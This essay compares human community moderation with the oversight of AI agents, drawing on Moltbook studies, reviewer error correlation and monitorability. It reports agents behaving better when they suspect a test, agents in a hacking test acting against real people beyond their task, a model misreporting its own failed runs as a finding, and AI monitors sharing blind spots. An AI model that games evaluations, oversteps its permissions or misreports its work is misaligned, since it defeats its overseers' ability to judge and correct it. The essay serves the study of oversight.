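Any deterrent therefore has to work on the operator. A company that sells access to a model can suspend a paying customer, and a suspension is harder to evade than a block on a username. This isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because they have no such account to suspend.

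Reputation also helps moderators predict conduct, because people will probably keep editing in much the same way. An agent's name is a poor guide, since its operator can replace the model behind it overnight. But the record of an exact combination of model, instructions and tools could be more informative than any one person's record, because thousands of copies can contribute to it. If a combination has completed 10,000 similar, independent actions without harm, its true rate of harm is probably below 3 in 10,000. This assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm, which was not true of the errors on Scots Wikipedia. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a different kind of task or after an update.

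### Warnings and memory

When a user tells a coding agent not to overwrite a shared branch, the warning becomes part of the text the model reads for the rest of that session, but the model does not change. A session started the next morning will not include the warning unless someone has saved it in a file of standing instructions or the developer has retrained the model. Sessions running at the same time do not receive it either.

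An agent can save notes on its own mistakes, but models do not yet seem to make good use of experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from earlier games. But obeying a clear prohibition is easier than working out a strategy, so a saved rule may work where a general lesson would not.

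The wording of the rule probably matters too. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, found that hard constraints in agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. Newcomers to r/science complied more when moderators posted the rules, but a polite notice may achieve less with agents.

### Norms among agents on Moltbook

Members of a human forum often correct one another, which saves moderators work. Researchers have looked for the same habit among AI agents on Moltbook, a close copy of Reddit that opened in January 2026, with communities called submolts. A user points an agent to a public instruction file. The agent then registers and returns on a schedule to read, post and vote, without anyone approving each action.

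Feng and colleagues studied Moltbook's first month. Of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, 130 contained a group of similar posts that a language model judged to follow a clear norm. But a repeated pattern is weak evidence of a norm, because agents may post alike without expecting others to do the same. Some of the patterns were only the fixed format of posts that created or traded a digital token called mbc-20.

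That token also provided a better test. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96% of everything posted on Moltbook that day. Token posts appeared in 47 of the 160 communities whose descriptions were unrelated to cryptocurrency or trading. In those 160 communities, the researchers also found 886 posts that discussed the tokens in ordinary language, and 305 of those were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that had received no token posts.

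Agents evidently object to spam, but there is no sign that their complaints stopped any of it. Votes did not help much either. *Form Without Function* found that they carried little signal, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes. That leaves very few votes to distinguish good posts from bad among the rest.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked at whether agents warn one another about risky instructions. They searched 39,026 posts for language that urges action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found it in 18.4%. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe", although approval was more common than warning overall. A keyword search cannot distinguish a dangerous command from harmless advice, and the data do not show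 whether any agent carried out an instruction or held back after a warning.

Goyal and colleagues report that another paper, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), found no observable socialisation among agents even after sustained interaction. This is compatible with the earlier findings because a model trained on text from human forums may complain about spam on its first day, without having learned anything from the other agents.

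#### How far people directed the agents

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour originated with the agents. Manik and Wang describe it as social regulation without human oversight, but Goyal and colleagues cite a study that found only a minority of active agents were autonomous. Goyal's team could not tell which agents these were, because the public data do not include the agents' prompts.

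An operator can write a lot of caution into an agent's prompt. Under one set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents are to avoid controversial positions, ignore instructions in other agents' posts and not act when in doubt. If an agent with similar rules warns another about a risky command, it may just be following its operator's instructions.

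Feng and colleagues' data provide some evidence that operators do not closely direct their agents. They compared what agents wrote with the descriptions in the agents' profiles. Only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments matched closely, compared with 5% expected from random pairing, so the profiles had little visible influence on what agents posted. But a public profile may leave out most of the private prompt, and an operator can also tell an agent what to post.

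In the five Moltbook communities that Goyal and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the most active 1% of people in matching Reddit communities. A few operators may therefore have had a lot of influence, and an apparent community norm could come from the instructions they gave their agents.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

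A second reviewer is useful because they may notice what the first one missed. If three reviewers each miss 20% of bad items and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of bad items get past all three. If they always miss the same items, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and 20% still get through.

This matters because AI systems now do much of the reviewing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to use one leading AI agent to monitor another.

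*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors.

Suppose that forecasters are equally accurate and have no overall bias. If the correlation between their errors is r, averaging n forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's mean squared error:

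share left = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

| Forecasts averaged | People, r = 0.2 | Models, r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| 100 | 21% | 77% |

Under these assumptions, three people would be far more useful than one, while a hundred models would be only slightly more useful than three. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research, and forecasting a news event differs from reviewing a command. The models are also old, but newer ones will not necessarily have less in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, though these also make fewer errors. It was also larger for models with the same developer or base architecture, so using another developer's model as the reviewer should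 help somewhat.

People share blind spots too. Wikipedia's patrollers, for example, tended to accept well-formatted hoaxes. But a community can recruit people with different knowledge and interests, while copies of one model all start with the same training.

#### A preference for their own work

A model may also judge its own work too kindly. When Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, they preferred their own output to better human work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

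Researchers call this self-preference, and it is easy to mismeasure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. That objection applies less to Epoch AI's finding because the human work was better.

The size of the bias varies widely. In *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, and others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on images and text, and found signs that models in the same family favour one another.

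Using a reviewer model from another developer might not remove the preference for AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models tend to prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. People sometimes share this preference. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors, as well as an AI judge, usually preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews written by well-paid experts. A model's preference for AI text therefore doesn't prove bias, and checking for bias requires comparing the model's choices with careful human judgments.

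### Tests that an agent may recognise

Auditors examine a sample and assume the rest is similar. This is reasonable for saved Wikipedia edits, because inspecting an edit cannot change what its author already did. The assumption can fail if an agent recognises that it is being tested. AISI found that one model often considered, during a test, that it might be under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

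In an invented example, an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of every 100 tasks that it treats as real, but in only 1 of every 10,000 that it suspects are tests. If it suspects 90% of the tasks in an audit, the audit will find harm in about 0.11% of tasks. In ordinary use, where it suspects none, the rate is 1%, about nine times as high. Adding more tasks of the same kind to the audit would make its estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be too low.

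A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior. People also behave differently when they expect a check, as the MovieLens experiment showed. Overseers can avoid much of the problem by sampling records of real work after the agent finishes. That does not help with rare catastrophes, because there may be no real cases to sample.

### Speed and irreversible harm

Moderators usually have time to react because people write slowly. The busiest agent in Goyal and colleagues' sample made 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, or about one every five minutes, day and night. The busiest person in the matching Reddit communities made 216. If a flag takes half an hour to reach a moderator, a person writing one abusive comment every ten minutes will have added three more, while an agent writing one every second will have added 1,800.

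Stopping a single account also achieves more when that account produces so much. A simple limit on posts per hour would hardly affect most people but would have drastically reduced that agent's output.

Removing posts after they appear works only if the harm can be reversed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in a test of hacking skills took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. Nobody could undo those actions the way an editor reverts a change on Wikipedia.

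People who run agents themselves noticed this problem early. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied the first discussions on r/openclaw, a Reddit community about software for running agents on one's own machine. Members talked about control in practical terms, such as who may run what, within which limits, and how to roll it back. In the researchers' reading, control on r/moltbook had more to do with whether an agent's posts were legitimate and who was responsible for them. This contrast is tentative because one analyst assigned the topics to themes.

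An AI agent's operator can choose where the agent works, which Wikipedia cannot do with a vandal. The agent can change a copy of a database, and a person or program can compare the copy with the original before anything becomes permanent. This makes it easy to discard many actions that would otherwise be irreversible. It doesn't work for an email or a payment, which has no effect until it is sent outside the copy and can't be discarded after that.

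### Work that reviewers cannot judge

A community that has a specialist can ask them to check a doubtful article. But even a specialist may miss a fault behind an agent's plausible result.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch AI's staff recognised the mistake because they do this kind of research themselves, but someone who read only the conclusions might have believed them.

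In another test, agents tried to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), whose subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". The researchers could compare the agents' results with the human paper, but on a new problem there may be no such paper, and a reviewer would have to judge whether a small gain was disappointing or the best anyone could do.

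The difficulty is smaller when a program can check the result, as good tests can for some software. No such check existed for the articles on Scots Wikipedia.

### Complete records and repeatable runs

Moderators normally see little beyond what contributors publish. An agent's operator can record every command, result and message to other agents, along with any reasoning the model writes out.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. With a full log, an investigator can see which file an agent read just before it made a mistake, whereas a moderator who wants to know why a person made a bad edit generally has to ask them.

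The operator can also run the task again by restoring the original files and starting 200 copies of the agent, half of them with one detail changed. Researchers studying Reddit, by contrast, cannot observe the same user both with and without a removal.

Suppose an agent deletes branches on a shared server after being asked to "clean up old branches". The operator gives 100 copies of the agent the same request and asks another 100 to clean up only the branches on the user's computer. If 30 of the first group delete shared branches and only one of the second does, the original wording almost certainly contributed to the deletion. The test takes an afternoon and harms no one, because all 200 copies work on duplicates of the files.

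A single rerun of an agent may not reproduce its mistake, because a model's output varies. The websites and people the agent dealt with will not return to their earlier state, and the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. Logs are useful only if a person or an automated system examines them, and OpenAI has found that this can be very expensive. AISI warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so logs may become less informative.

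### The lower cost of refusing

An agent does not leave after a wrongful refusal, as a newcomer to Wikipedia may. It normally tries something else.

Overseers of AI agents can therefore use a much more sensitive filter. Claude Code's fast filter raises false alarms 8.5% of the time. A Wikipedia bot with the same rate would undo about 8,200 of 97,000 good edits. For an agent, most of these false alarms only lead to a second check.

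An operator can also suspend an agent on weak evidence, though suspending a volunteer on the same evidence would be unfair. If the suspicion proves wrong, the operator can restart the agent where it stopped, with its instructions and files intact.

Too many refusals still harm the person waiting for the work. They slow the agent down, which may hurt urgent tasks and may lead an impatient user to turn off the checks or choose a less careful product. The overseer can measure these effects, unlike the loss of discouraged newcomers, by tracking how long tasks take and how often users disable the checks.

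### One correction for every copy

Each new member of a community has to learn its norms, and some never do. With AI agents, a developer can correct the model or the instructions that every copy receives. Suppose a fault causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and users run 50,000 sessions a day. If users only warned their own agents after each incident, there would still be about 50 new incidents every day. One successful correction by the developer would prevent nearly all of them, including in sessions whose users had never heard of the problem.

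Moltbook provides some evidence of how quickly this can work. *Form Without Function* found that post volume, spam and the rate of upvoting all shifted when the agents' instructions changed, but a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted. The study attributes those traits to the models themselves, so the developers would have to change them.

A correction to a model does not reach everyone, because people who run downloaded models and businesses that have postponed an update can keep the old version. A bad correction spreads as widely as a good one, and a good one can be hard to find, as Anthropic discovered with Claude Code's classifier.

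Developers can find many such problems before a release by running the new version on recorded tasks, much as Wikipedia's volunteers test an edit filter in log-only mode. Developers can then use the new version in a randomly chosen 1% of sessions and compare the results with the rest. Reddit's randomised test of Post Guidance took weeks, but a developer whose agents run 50,000 sessions a day would have 500 sessions with the new version after the first day.
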